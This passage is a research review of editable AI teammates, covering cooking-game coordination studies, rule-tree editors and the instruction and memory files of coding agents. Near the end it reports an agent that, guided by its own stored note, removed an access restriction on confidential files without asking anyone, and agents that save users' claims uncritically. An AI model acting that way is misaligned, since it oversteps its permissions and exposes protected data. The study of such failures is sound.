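If people always did better with every round, practice alone would explain the editors' improvement. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports how scores change over a longer series of rounds. It presents software for running such experiments online and includes a demonstration in a copy of Cramped Room. People recruited on Mechanical Turk played 20 rounds with the same partner, either another person or a network trained by self-play that never changed. Removing inactive participants left 23 people who played with the network and 18 pairs of people.

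Pairs of people improved steadily, but people who played with the network showed no significant change over the 20 rounds. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the network could do most of the work alone, so its skill masked whatever the humans were learning. Two copies of the network playing together delivered about 7.5 soups per round, well above what the network achieved with people.

The humans did change, however, delivering a growing share of the soups themselves over the rounds while the total stayed about the same. A team can therefore still be reorganizing its work when its score is flat. Similarly, bin Kamruddin and colleagues found that people in their herding task did about as well with the learned agents as with the rule-based one because they adapted to whichever agent they had.

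For the 2024 experiment, this modestly supports the view that practice with a fixed partner doesn't always raise the score. It doesn't carry over directly, because a network that can run the kitchen alone leaves less room for improvement than a tree with three leaves. McDonald and Gonzalez describe their studies as proofs of concept, not definitive experiments. They recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. Before playing, the people paired with the network sat through a simulated waiting room, so some of them may have thought their partner was human.

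The pairs of people are perhaps the better comparison for editing, because both members could change. Their scores were still rising well after the fourth round, where the 2024 experiment stopped. A team whose agent changes between rounds might need at least as long.

### Stronger partners that nobody edits

Newer training methods have since beaten Fictitious Co-Play. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, train an agent with partners chosen to expose its weaknesses. A second program picks each partner to maximize the agent's regret, which is

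V(P, P) − V(P, C).

V(P, P) is the score that partner P gets with a copy of itself, and V(P, C) is its score with C, the agent being trained. A partner that scores 400 with its copy and 250 with the agent has a regret of 150, so there is a good strategy that the agent can't yet join in. A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with its copy, so the second program gains nothing by choosing it. To rule out partners that sabotage the game, all partners come from a fixed generative model trained only on cooperative play.

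Chaudhary and colleagues tested the agent with 40 people on two maps. The comparison included five methods, among them Fictitious Co-Play. On Counter Circuit, the agent's scores didn't differ significantly from those of the best earlier method. On Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks choose between onions and tomatoes as they do on Optional Collaboration, the agent scored 38% higher.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the kitchen as well as the partner. Its method, CECP, first trains a set of partners on many computer-generated kitchens. It then trains the final agent with versions of those partners from early, middle and late stages of their training. The agent must also predict what will happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. In a test with 73 people on Coordination Ring and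 Counter Circuit, CECP scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play and four other methods, although it had never trained on either map and most of the others had. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

This network adjusts to its partner during a round. In one situation on Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its simulated partner was well trained, apparently relying on the partner to add another. With a less trained partner, it tended to take the onion to the other pot, where it would complete a soup. The cooking tree can't do this because it has no memory. A user could write a different rule for a clumsy partner, but only after noticing the need for one.

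In both of these studies, each person played only one round with each agent on a map. The results therefore show how far behind an editable tree is likely to start, but not whether its user could catch up by the tenth round. Users also can't tell either of these agents what they would prefer to do, such as make tomato soup.

### A better test

No one seems to have replicated the 2024 experiment or run a longer study of people editing a teammate's tree, although a small study could easily escape notice. Paleja and colleagues call for more rounds, and for trees that start out as strong as networks.

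A new experiment should give every group the same starting policy, a good one with enough rules to be worth modifying. This could be a tree distilled from a strong network, or one like the tree that Zhang and colleagues had a language model write for Cramped Room. That tree has branches that infer the partner's next action from their last action, which would give users something more interesting to edit than two leaves. For the black-box condition, the researchers can hide the starting tree from users. An additional group could play with a newer network, to show how well people do with the best partner available, but this shouldn't be the main comparison.

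Besides the editing, visible-tree and hidden-tree groups, two more groups would answer the objections above. One would start from an empty tree. In the other, each participant would be matched with an editor and would play with that editor's trees, round by round, without editing them. The matched participants could also read the trees, so that they had the same information as the editors. If they scored as well as the editors, the edits would be good cooking rules for anybody. If the editors scored higher, the benefit would come from fitting the agent to a particular person, or from the thinking that goes into an edit.

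The number of rounds depends mostly on time. In 2024, a round took almost nine minutes with questionnaires and editing, so 20 rounds would take about three hours. The researchers could spread the rounds over several days, use a single map and ask about workload only occasionally. Spreading the rounds out would also show whether users still understand their own trees a week later.

Before collecting any data, the researchers should commit to one main measure. A good choice is each person's average over the last five rounds, with editing switched off so that the agent stays the same. An average doesn't reward variability as a best score does, and it is much less noisy than a single round. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation in single-round scores with 80% power, a comparison needs

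n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

people per group if it uses one round. Suppose half of the variance in those scores comes from lasting differences between people and half from luck in the particular round. Averaging five rounds cuts the luck to a fifth, which leaves 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the variance, and the number needed falls to about 38. Five groups would then take 190 people. That is nearly four times as many as in 2024, but it is feasible. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each played the card game Hanabi four times with one AI partner and four times with another.

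The researchers should also include people from outside engineering, and divide participants by their familiarity with decision trees before assigning them to groups. They could then test directly whether editing helps participants more if they already know decision trees.

At the end, every editor could play a few extra rounds with the original tree and with their own final tree, in random order and without knowing which is which. Practice affects both trees equally by then, so the difference in performance shows how much the edits help that person. It would somewhat overstate the benefit, because the editor has formed habits around the new tree. Comparing editors with the hidden-tree group helps correct for this, since that group has had 20 rounds to get used to the original. If editors do better with their own tree than that group does with the original, unfamiliarity with the original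 tree can't be the reason.

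## Dividing the editing between the person and the machine

In the 2024 experiment, the person made every change to the tree, except in the AI-led group, where the machine did. The two can also share the work. A program can tune the numbers in rules that a person wrote, or rewrite the rules and ask the person to approve the result. An agent can also adjust to its partner from what it observes, without anyone editing its policy.

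### Who starts the change

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, a system is called adaptive if it automatically shifts control between person and machine in response to a trigger, and adaptable if people start the shift (Johnson, 2025, *Teaming with Technology*). *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists possible triggers, including critical events, the operator's performance and the operator's physiology. A driving paper, *Adaptive automation*, gives the example of a car that returns control to an inattentive driver. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an adaptable interface on which pilots of several drones switched between four modes, from manual control to high-level "plays". The pilots wanted the added flexibility of using several modes within one task.

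In these terms, human-led policy modification is adaptable and AI-led modification is adaptive. The match is loose, because the human-factors experiments mostly change which jobs the machine does, and they do so while the person is working, whereas a policy edit happens between rounds and changes how the machine does its job.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, report two experiments in which people watched for failures, managed resources and did a tracking task that switched between automatic and manual control. In one experiment, participants' brain signals triggered the switch. In the other, some participants decided when to switch, which gave them a fourth task. Those with this control managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than those without it. Workload was also lower with the adaptive system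 than with the adaptable one, although this compares results from separate experiments.

Another experiment suggests the opposite about workload. In it, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process, then worked for four hours under one of three automation schemes. None of the schemes clearly improved performance. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Workload, fatigue and anxiety were higher when the automation responded to how well people were performing. What triggers a change may therefore matter as much as whether the person or the machine starts it. In a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, Johnson found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance.

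The objection that adaptable systems add to the user's workload is weaker between rounds, when the user has nothing else to do. The main drawbacks of editing are then time and tedium, and a program can reduce both.

### Improving rules that a person wrote

In CoExplain, the editor in *Editable XAI*, the user first writes a decision tree. CoExplain converts the tree into a neural network so that it can use gradients to train it on data, and after training it gives the user a new tree.

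Take an invented tree that answers A if x₁ is at least 5. Otherwise, it answers A if x₂ is at least 8, and B if not. Each test becomes two neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". For the first test these are σ(x₁ − 5) and σ(5 − x₁), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, like the one in the IDCT's soft nodes. A path through the tree requires several results at once, so the next layer combines them with

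p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1),

which is 1 only if p and q are both 1. The last layer adds up the paths that lead to the same answer and caps the total at 1.

*Editable XAI* describes this conversion as exact. It is exact if every test gives 0 or 1, but not with the smooth curve as printed. For x₁ = 4.5 and x₂ = 7.5, the tree outputs B. In the network, each "no" is worth 0.62 and each "yes" 0.38, so B scores 0.62 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.24. A scores 0.38 from the first test and nothing from the second, so the network outputs A. A steeper curve would limit such disagreements to inputs closer to the thresholds.

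The user can then ask for one of two kinds of improvement. A threshold improvement holds everything in the network fixed except the thresholds, so the tree keeps its shape while "at least 5" might become "at least 5.5". The user can also lock a threshold. A topology improvement lets training change the whole network, including spare neurons that start with zero weight, so the new tree can add, drop or rearrange tests. To keep it close to the user's tree, training minimizes

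L = L_data + λ₁ L_behavior + λ₂ L_topology.

L_data measures errors on the training data. L_behavior measures how much the new tree's answers differ from those of the user's tree. L_topology is based on the number of insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into the other. This count has no gradient, so a second model learns to predict it from the network's weights. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders, and the editor shows the old and new trees side by side so that the user can accept all or some of the changes.

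### The comparison with 43 participants

The researchers assigned 15 people to read the AI's rules without changing them, 14 to edit them by hand and 14 to edit them with CoExplain. Everyone worked on incomes, house prices and heart disease. The guideline rules came from different data than the AI's training, so the table gives accuracy on both.

| | Read-only | Editing by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
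| Accuracy on data like the AI's training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data like those behind the guideline rules | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the final tree into the guideline tree | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answers, before seeing its rules for the case | 61–67% | 81–89% | 81–84% |
| Edits per task | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing per task | – | 3.62 | 1.59 |
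| Editing time per task | – | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

When people edited the rules by hand, they lost accuracy on the AI's own kind of data. CoExplain recovered about half of that loss and halved the editing time. People who used it also understood the resulting AI about as well as those who had written every rule themselves. This matters for a teammate, because a readable policy loses much of its purpose if a program improves the rules but leaves the user unable to predict them.

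The figures for the guideline data are less certain. The type of editor had no statistically significant overall effect on that measure, although its effect varied strongly between the three tasks. CoExplain's 4-point advantage over editing by hand could easily be chance.

On the heart disease task, a network needed labels for 148 of the 460 cases to match CoExplain's average. The researchers estimated that labeling those cases would take about 16 minutes, at 6.6 seconds per label.

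All of this concerns classification, where each person or house in the data has a correct answer, so L_data is easy to compute. A cook's decision has no such label, because whether it was right to fetch a dish depends on what both cooks do next. For teamwork, a builder would have to replace L_data with the expected score, which requires a simulator and a model of the partner. In the cooking tree, the program would also have to tune the odds in the leaves instead of thresholds.

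In CoExplain, the network makes the predictions, and the displayed tree agreed with it in about 97% of cases. At that rate, an agent making 20 decisions a round would depart from the displayed rules roughly once every two rounds. A teammate should therefore act on the displayed tree, even if the network scores slightly higher.

### Revising one branch at a time

A language model can make the changes without a person. Co-π-tree, the method with which Zhang and colleagues produced their tree for Cramped Room, repeats four steps ten times:

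1. A language model (GPT-4o) writes two trees. One predicts what the partner is about to do, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. The model then translates both into Python code.
2. The code plays with a simulated partner. This produces a score and a trace, a readable log of each scene, the chosen action, whether the agent could carry it out, and whether the prediction about the partner was right.
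3. If the new score is at least as high as the best so far, the program keeps the new trees. Otherwise it goes back to the old ones.
4. The language model reads the trace of the best version, names a branch that did damage, and proposes a change to that branch for the next attempt.

After each attempt that fails to improve the score, the program makes the language model's output more random so that it includes less obvious changes.

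In the Cramped Room example, where the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7, one rule originally sent an empty-handed agent for a dish whenever a soup was ready. The revised rule sends it for an onion instead if any pot still has room. Read literally, this change can't have had any effect, because Cramped Room has only one pot, and a pot with a finished soup is full. Another revision has an agent holding a dish pick up an onion when all the pots are idle, although a cook can carry only one thing. A person reading the proposed rules would have had a good chance of noticing both problems.

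Some of the rise may be luck, since the program keeps the best of ten noisy scores. Soups are worth 20 points, so an average of 186.7 implies three test rounds or a multiple of three. Suppose there were three and that round scores have a standard deviation of 18, as in the paper's main results for this map. The best of ten equally good versions would then score about

1.54 × 18 / √3 ≈ 16

points above their true average. But Zhang and colleagues also tested finished trees with partners that had played no part in the revisions. On Cramped Room, trees with revisions averaged about 181 points and trees without them about 162, so most of the gain seems to be real. On Forced Coordination, the revisions brought no improvement at all. Zhang and colleagues explain that a tree can become fitted to one partner's habits for passing things across the counter, and then serve a partner with other habits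 badly.

They also recruited 20 volunteers, most of whom didn't know Overcooked, and gave them at least five practice rounds. Each volunteer then played two rounds with each agent, one in each cook's position. The full method had the highest average score on all five maps, ahead of both a version whose action tree ignored the prediction about the partner and one that made no predictions. The trees didn't change between the two rounds, so the study didn't test revising a tree during teamwork.

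A person could edit the tree, since every rule is an explicit condition and action, but nobody does in this method. The loop could also run on rounds played with the user, though nobody has reported testing this. After each round, the language model would read the trace and propose a change to one branch, which the user would accept, alter or refuse. On Forced Coordination, where a tree fitted to one simulated partner works poorly with others, the trace would then record the habits of the agent's actual partner.

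### Adapting without an edit

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) keep the agent's policy fixed and let it respond to a record of recent rounds. They first trained 36 simulated partners with hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes, and then trained a best possible teammate for each one. CooT is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Given the last five rounds and the current situation, it learns to predict what the best teammate for that partner would do. The record starts empty with each new partner. Each finished round is added to it, eventually replacing the oldest one, while the network's weights stay the same.

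Thirty-six people played eight consecutive rounds on Coordination Ring with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points a round, and the next best agent averaged 53.0. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. These averages don't show whether teams improved between the first round and the eighth, and participants rated CooT only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up (3.1 versus 2.9). With simulated partners, CooT's scores rose over about the first 15 rounds.

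Wang and colleagues also switched the simulated partner without warning. CooT took one to six rounds, 3.7 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. The delay makes sense because the record needs five rounds to clear completely. A user who wants to try a new strategy would have to play it against an agent that is still responding to the old one. With an editor, the user could change the agent before the next round. But CooT requires no effort from the user, and it also picks up habits that the user would never think to write down.

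An agent that adapts by itself can also bring back the problem of both partners changing at once. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train agents for partners who also adapt. They begin with fixed partners, each committed to one of three salads. A second set of agents trains with these and learns to wait until the partner's choice is clear. The final agent trains with this second set and learns to choose a salad early so that its partner can follow. In a study with 25 people, teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of rounds with this agent and in 52.0% with PACE, an earlier adaptive method. People also felt less time pressure with the new agent. When Biswas and colleagues trained PACE in the same nested way, its success rate with simulated adaptive partners rose from 56% to 83%, so the order of training seems to matter more than the network's design.

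For an editable teammate, this suggests that only one side should lead at a time. After the user edits the agent's policy, the program could leave it unchanged for a few rounds and propose its own changes only once the user has got used to the edited policy.

Cross-training, which Nikolaidis and Shah introduced in 2013, gives the machine better evidence about what the user wants. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes its two phases. In the forward phase, the person and robot play their normal roles, and the robot estimates how the person acts. In the rotation phase, they swap roles, and the robot infers from the person's demonstration how the person wants it to do its part. In the cooking game, a user who normally cooks would spend a round supplying ingredients and would put the onions where they want the robot to put them.

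*A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that cross-training significantly improved team performance on a task in which one partner places parts and the other drills them. People who had swapped roles with the robot also saw it much more positively than those who had trained it with standard reinforcement learning. The method has to learn a separate model of each person, so more complex tasks need many rounds of training, which can be tedious. It also produces no rule the user can check. A builder could combine it with an editor by fitting a small tree to the user's demonstration and letting the user correct the tree.

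### Giving each decision to whoever has the knowledge

The user could set the goals while the program tunes the numbers and checks what each rule does across many situations. Users know their own preferences best, and the program has far more rounds to learn from.

Suppose the user wants more tomato soup and writes a rule that sends the agent for a tomato whenever the user is holding one. The program keeps that rule and tunes the probabilities in the agent's other leaves so that enough dishes still arrive. It then simulates some rounds and finds that the agent brings a surplus tomato when the pot needs only one more. The program can describe the problem and propose an extra test, but the user should decide whether to add it, because they may want the surplus tomato for the next soup.

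People seem to divide the work in a similar way when they can. A pharmacy student who used CoExplain accepted its threshold for maximum heart rate because she didn't know the normal range. Another participant trusted his own judgment about house prices, a subject he knew. The participants in the earlier study who edited by hand had asked for this kind of help with thresholds.

The right division of editing depends on the person and the task. A nurse's judgment of what counts as high blood pressure may be better than a threshold learned from a small data set. A user's preferences may also depend on consequences they haven't seen. Someone who asks for tomato soup may change their mind on learning that the team would then make half as many soups. The program should therefore report how much a preference would reduce performance and leave the decision to the user.

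Who writes the first rules may also matter. The 2024 procedure starts from the machine's rules, which *Editable XAI* warns could bias people towards the machine's suggestions. *Editable XAI* tested only the case in which the person writes the rules and the program improves them.

### When an improvement undoes what the user meant

A program that improves the score will tend to remove edits the user made knowing they would lower it. Suppose the tomato rule lowers the team's score by 20 points a round, and the program subtracts 5 points for every change it makes to the user's tree. If it can undo the rule with two changes, it gains 20 points and loses 10. A larger penalty would protect this rule, but it would not protect an edit that lowers the score by more, and it would also block useful repairs.

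One option is to let the user lock a rule. In CoExplain, a locked threshold stays fixed, but during a topology improvement, changing a restricted rule only incurs a heavier penalty, because freezing the rule might make the tree less accurate. Training can still change the rule if the gain is large enough. That may be acceptable in a tree that predicts house prices, but it wouldn't be for a rule that checks whether a partner's hands are clear of a hot pot.

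Another safeguard is to show users every change and let them refuse it, but they may still accept bad ones. CoExplain's users accepted 89.74% of its changes, perhaps because the suggestions were good, but some people also deferred to the program. After the program repeatedly dropped the age of the house from his rules, one participant concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Others objected, for instance when it removed bedrooms and bathrooms. A missing feature is easy to see, but users of a cooking agent might not notice that its chance of fetching a tomato had fallen from 80% to 30%.

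The user could instead change the program's objective. If tomato soup earns an extra 20 points in training, the program will look for better ways to make it and has no reason to remove it. But the user has to choose the size of the bonus, and one that is too large could make the agent cook nothing else.

An improvement can also change the user's rule and still serve the user's purpose. The user who told the supplying agent to "get an onion" didn't mean it should stop bringing dishes, so a program that restored the dishes would be doing what they wanted. The 43-participant study offers some support. CoExplain's final trees were further from the guideline rules than the trees people edited by hand, yet they were at least as accurate on the data behind those rules. But the researchers could check the result against known answers, whereas when a user wants tomato soup, only the user can say whether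 the agent is still doing what they meant.

An editing program could get some of this information by asking, at each edit, whether the user wants the change for its own sake or expects it to raise the score. It would lock the changes users want for their own sake and treat the others as guesses that it may test and correct. Some users won't know. For example, people who used McDonald and Gonzalez's dials to divide the work may have had both reasons.

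## Editing the instructions and memory of language-model agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, changing them and running commands. It has no decision tree, and nobody can read its rules from the network's weights. But the model chooses each action on the basis of text, and some of that text stays on disk between sessions. In the notation used earlier, its policy is

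π_θ(a | o, c),

where θ is the model's weights, o is the current task with everything the agent has seen while working on it, and c is the stored text. The weights stay fixed from one session to the next, so a user who wants a different policy edits c. McDonald and Gonzalez's dials also steered a fixed network through its inputs. Here the input can be any text at all, and the agent may have written some of it.

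A session takes the place of a round. The user watches the agent work, finds a bad choice, changes the text and starts a new session. A coding agent's model interprets the instructions afresh each time it acts, whereas *InterPReT* turns them into a fixed program.

### Instructions and memories

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two kinds of stored text. Users write CLAUDE.md files, plain-text files for coding standards, workflows and project architecture. The agent writes "auto memory", notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, but according to Anthropic it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes, so a correction further down may never reach the model.

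OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar division. OpenAI's *Customization* describes AGENTS.md files for lasting instructions and "memories" for context learned from earlier work. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first looks for an instruction file that applies to all of a user's projects, then works down from the project's top folder to the one the user is working in. The user may therefore have to open several files to see everything that influences the agent. Codex looks for these files once per run, so an edit normally takes effect in the next session, as in the cooking experiment.

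When editing an instruction file, the user mostly writes down what they want. Correcting the agent's own notes is closer to editing a trained tree, because the user has to guess what experience led to a note and whether the note still holds.

Where the user makes the correction also matters. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies personal agents that go along with a user's claim and then save it. It reports that one such agent failed 36.3% of later tasks in the same subject area without any correction. Taking the claim back in conversation lowered this to 33.6%, while correcting the stored notes lowered it to 30.3%. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as correcting the notes.

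### What the files contain and whether they help

*On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025) found that build and run commands are the most common content of CLAUDE.md files, followed by implementation details and descriptions of the architecture. Half of the files also give an overview of the system. The study did not determine how the files change and decay over time. *Agent READMEs* (2025) points out that developers who keep these files in version control can maintain a consistent set of rules as the code evolves. Someone still has to update the files, because an agent that follows an outdated build command will waste time.

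*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled test covered here of whether such files help. It tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files. Each agent worked with no file, with a model-generated file or, for the second set, with the developers' file.

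| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-generated | 300 from popular projects | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Model-generated | 138 from less known projects | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Developer-written | 138 from less known projects | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | about +19% |

Neither kind of file made a significant difference compared with having none, but agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038). The agents ran more tests and searched more files when they had instructions, which explains the extra cost. Project overviews didn't help them find the relevant code sooner, although nearly all the files generated by three of the four models contained one.

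*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found lower costs instead. With an AGENTS.md file, agents produced 20% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) on average and finished 20% faster. Most of the token savings came from a few very expensive runs. A file may therefore save money when it prevents a costly mistake, but waste money when it only gives the agent more to do.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), one project's context file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, which cut the average attempt from about 45 minutes to 34. This comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact.

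Across all 17 of Khatri's tasks, the file had no measurable effect on whether the code worked. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. An experiment of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, so the result does not rule out a large effect. Khatri's analysis of the attempts that nearly succeeded is more informative. The agents had usually made an engineering mistake, such as a bug in an otherwise complete solution, that no fact about the project would have prevented.

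Stored text helps most when it contains something the agent can't find out for itself. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Without a note from an earlier session, agents picked the wrong module in all five runs, and with the note they never did. The researchers designed the project so that agents could identify the approved module only from the note, so this result is a best case for stored text.

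### Text written by people and text written by models

Coding agents can also load "skills", sets of instructions for one kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares skills that people had selected and edited with skills that an agent wrote for itself in a separate session. On three combinations of agent and model, the curated skills raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the self-written ones lowered it by 8 to 12. The gains from curated skills are far larger than those from repository files, perhaps because a skill explains how to do the task, while a repository file mostly describes the project.

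Models can write useful skills if a program improves them systematically. *Skill∞* (2026) reports these results on the same benchmark with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent, not optimized | 42.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Optimized automatically | 60.7% |

The curated skills still did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Users are probably wise to distrust the agent's first draft, but they can't assume their own version will beat one that a program has optimized.

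All these experiments measure success on separate tasks. None follows a person who reads the result, edits the file and works with the same agent again.

### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a method in which an agent keeps a "playbook" of lessons from its own experience. The playbook is a list of short items, each with an ID number and counts of how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. An item might hold a strategy, a fact about the subject or a common mistake.

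Three copies of the same language model share the work. The Generator attempts a task and marks which playbook items were useful or misleading. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns these lessons into new items or changes to old ones, and an ordinary program merges them into the playbook. The program also removes items that have nearly the same meaning as others.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates simulated apps such as email, this raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4. Without correct answers during learning, the agent still reached 57.2, because it could see whether its code ran. The method depends on this kind of feedback. On one financial task where the agent learned as it went, without correct answers or code to run, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

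Merging small changes matters because a model that rewrites all its notes at once can lose most of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this happen on AppWorld with an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. At one step the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. After one rewrite they had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. When the researchers replaced ACE's small changes with full rewrites, the average score on the easier AppWorld tasks dropped from 70.3 to 56.9, not far above the 53.3 for an agent without a playbook.

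Rewriting can do damage even when the notes don't shrink so suddenly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body of the paper gives 46%.)

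Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved exaggerates the drop in accuracy, since the model may have solved some by luck. But notes written in a single pass over the same solutions kept accuracy at 100%, so repeated updating seems to be the problem. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs fell from 55.1% after the first pass of updates to 38.5% after the tenth.

### How a rewrite can erase a correction

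Suppose a user finds that the agent has imported the wrong login module and adds this line to its notes: "In this project, use module B for logins. The team has approved only B." If a rewrite then cuts the notes to 122 tokens, this line of about 20 tokens would take up a sixth of them, so the rewrite would probably drop it. In the next session, the agent would again have no way to tell which module to use.

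Gentler rewrites can have the same result, only later. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping the line, the line's chance of surviving 14 rewrites is 0.95¹⁴, or just under one half. The user may not notice the loss, because the agent's average performance hardly depends on one line. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues made the Reflector give harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy on a financial task fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%.

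The line can also survive in a form the user didn't intend. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that models sometimes drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. "In this project, use module B" might become "use module B", which is wrong in the next project. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent wrote itself a note after a harmless request to delete a scratch file. In a later task, the note led it to remove a step that restricted access to confidential case files, without asking anyone. It acted unsafely in all ten runs with the note. The paper presents this as an illustration, so the ten runs don't show how often notes go wrong.

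ACE protects a correction better, since changing one item leaves the others unchanged. But its program might still merge two items with similar meanings, such as "use module B for logins" and "use module A for testing logins". It can also filter out items that the agent has marked as harmful. If the user adds "ask before deleting files", the agent will finish fewer tasks without interruption and might therefore mark the item as harmful. Both problems are hypothetical, since nobody edited the playbook in the ACE experiments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention letting experts remove wrong items as a direction for future work.

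*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for learning from users' corrections, bases every stored rule on the user's own words and removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. A user without such a system can protect corrections by putting them in the instruction file instead of the agent's notes, as long as the agent doesn't rewrite that file too. Keeping old versions would also help, but according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), agents' memory doesn't use the version control that already exists for the code.

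### Why reading the file isn't enough

A sentence in an instruction file doesn't set how often an agent will follow it, whereas a leaf in the cooking tree that gives "get a dish" a probability of 90% makes the agent choose a dish 90% of the time it reaches that leaf. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used a CLAUDE.md file to give Claude Code a rule that is hard to misunderstand, which was to begin every new or changed function with a short marker comment. Without the file, the agent never wrote the marker. With it, 60% to 68% of functions had the marker in the main conditions.

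Anthropic's documentation advises users to keep instructions specific and concise. But in McMillan's experiment, neither the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference. The rule was always one short instruction, so the experiment doesn't test whether wordy rules work less well.

McMillan also added a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. The agent wrote the marker in 64.1% of functions with this file and 63.7% without it. It apparently gave the second file little weight, perhaps because the marker rule was more specific and came with a reason, an internal audit. The result could be different with two equally specific rules, a conflict that can't arise in a tree.

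The task affected how often the agent followed the rule much more than the file did. The agent followed the rule in 84.4% of functions when it built a button and in 45.1% when it reorganized a sidebar. It also tended to follow the rule less often as a session went on. When it built a dashboard, it marked 98% of the first three functions in one category of files, but only 14% from the sixteenth onwards. A user who checked only the first few functions would conclude that the rule worked. McMillan found this decline while exploring the data, and it didn't appear in the same form in every task, so it needs a separate test.

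Newer models may follow instructions more often. Opus 4.7 wrote the marker in 82% of functions, although it ran with a newer version of Claude Code and different settings. Gloaguen and colleagues also concluded that agents generally follow their files, but they used an easier test. Agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. This shows that an instruction can affect behavior, but not that agents follow it every time. Projects that mention uv are also more likely to need it, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

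Zhou and colleagues measured how often agents follow real corrections. From 32 long coding sessions, they collected cases in which an agent had acted against a user's correction, and turned some of them into 19 new tasks with 29 checks. Six models then did the tasks under different conditions.

| What the agent had | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| No stored corrections | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
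| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus automatic checks while it worked | 70.1% |

Some agents were given the right rule, repeated it in their plans, and still broke it. *TellOnce* therefore turns a correction into a check when it can do so reliably, and otherwise keeps the rule as guidance only. A program tests simple requirements, and a language model judges the rest. If a check fails, the system can block the action or ask the agent to revise its work.

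Zhou and colleagues also tested whether corrections carry over to later tasks, which is closer to repeated teamwork. Agents received corrections during a series of learning tasks and then did new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna violated 34.7% of the user's preferences with *TellOnce*, 83.1% with Mem0 and 99.8% with no memory. But the users were simulated, with fixed preferences. They never read or edited the stored rules, and they had no habits to adjust when the agent changed.

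Unlike with the cooking tree, nobody can list every situation a coding agent might meet, so the user has to try the new text out. An unreliable agent can easily pass a short trial. If an agent follows a rule 65% of the time, independently on each occasion, it has a 27% chance of following it three times in a row.

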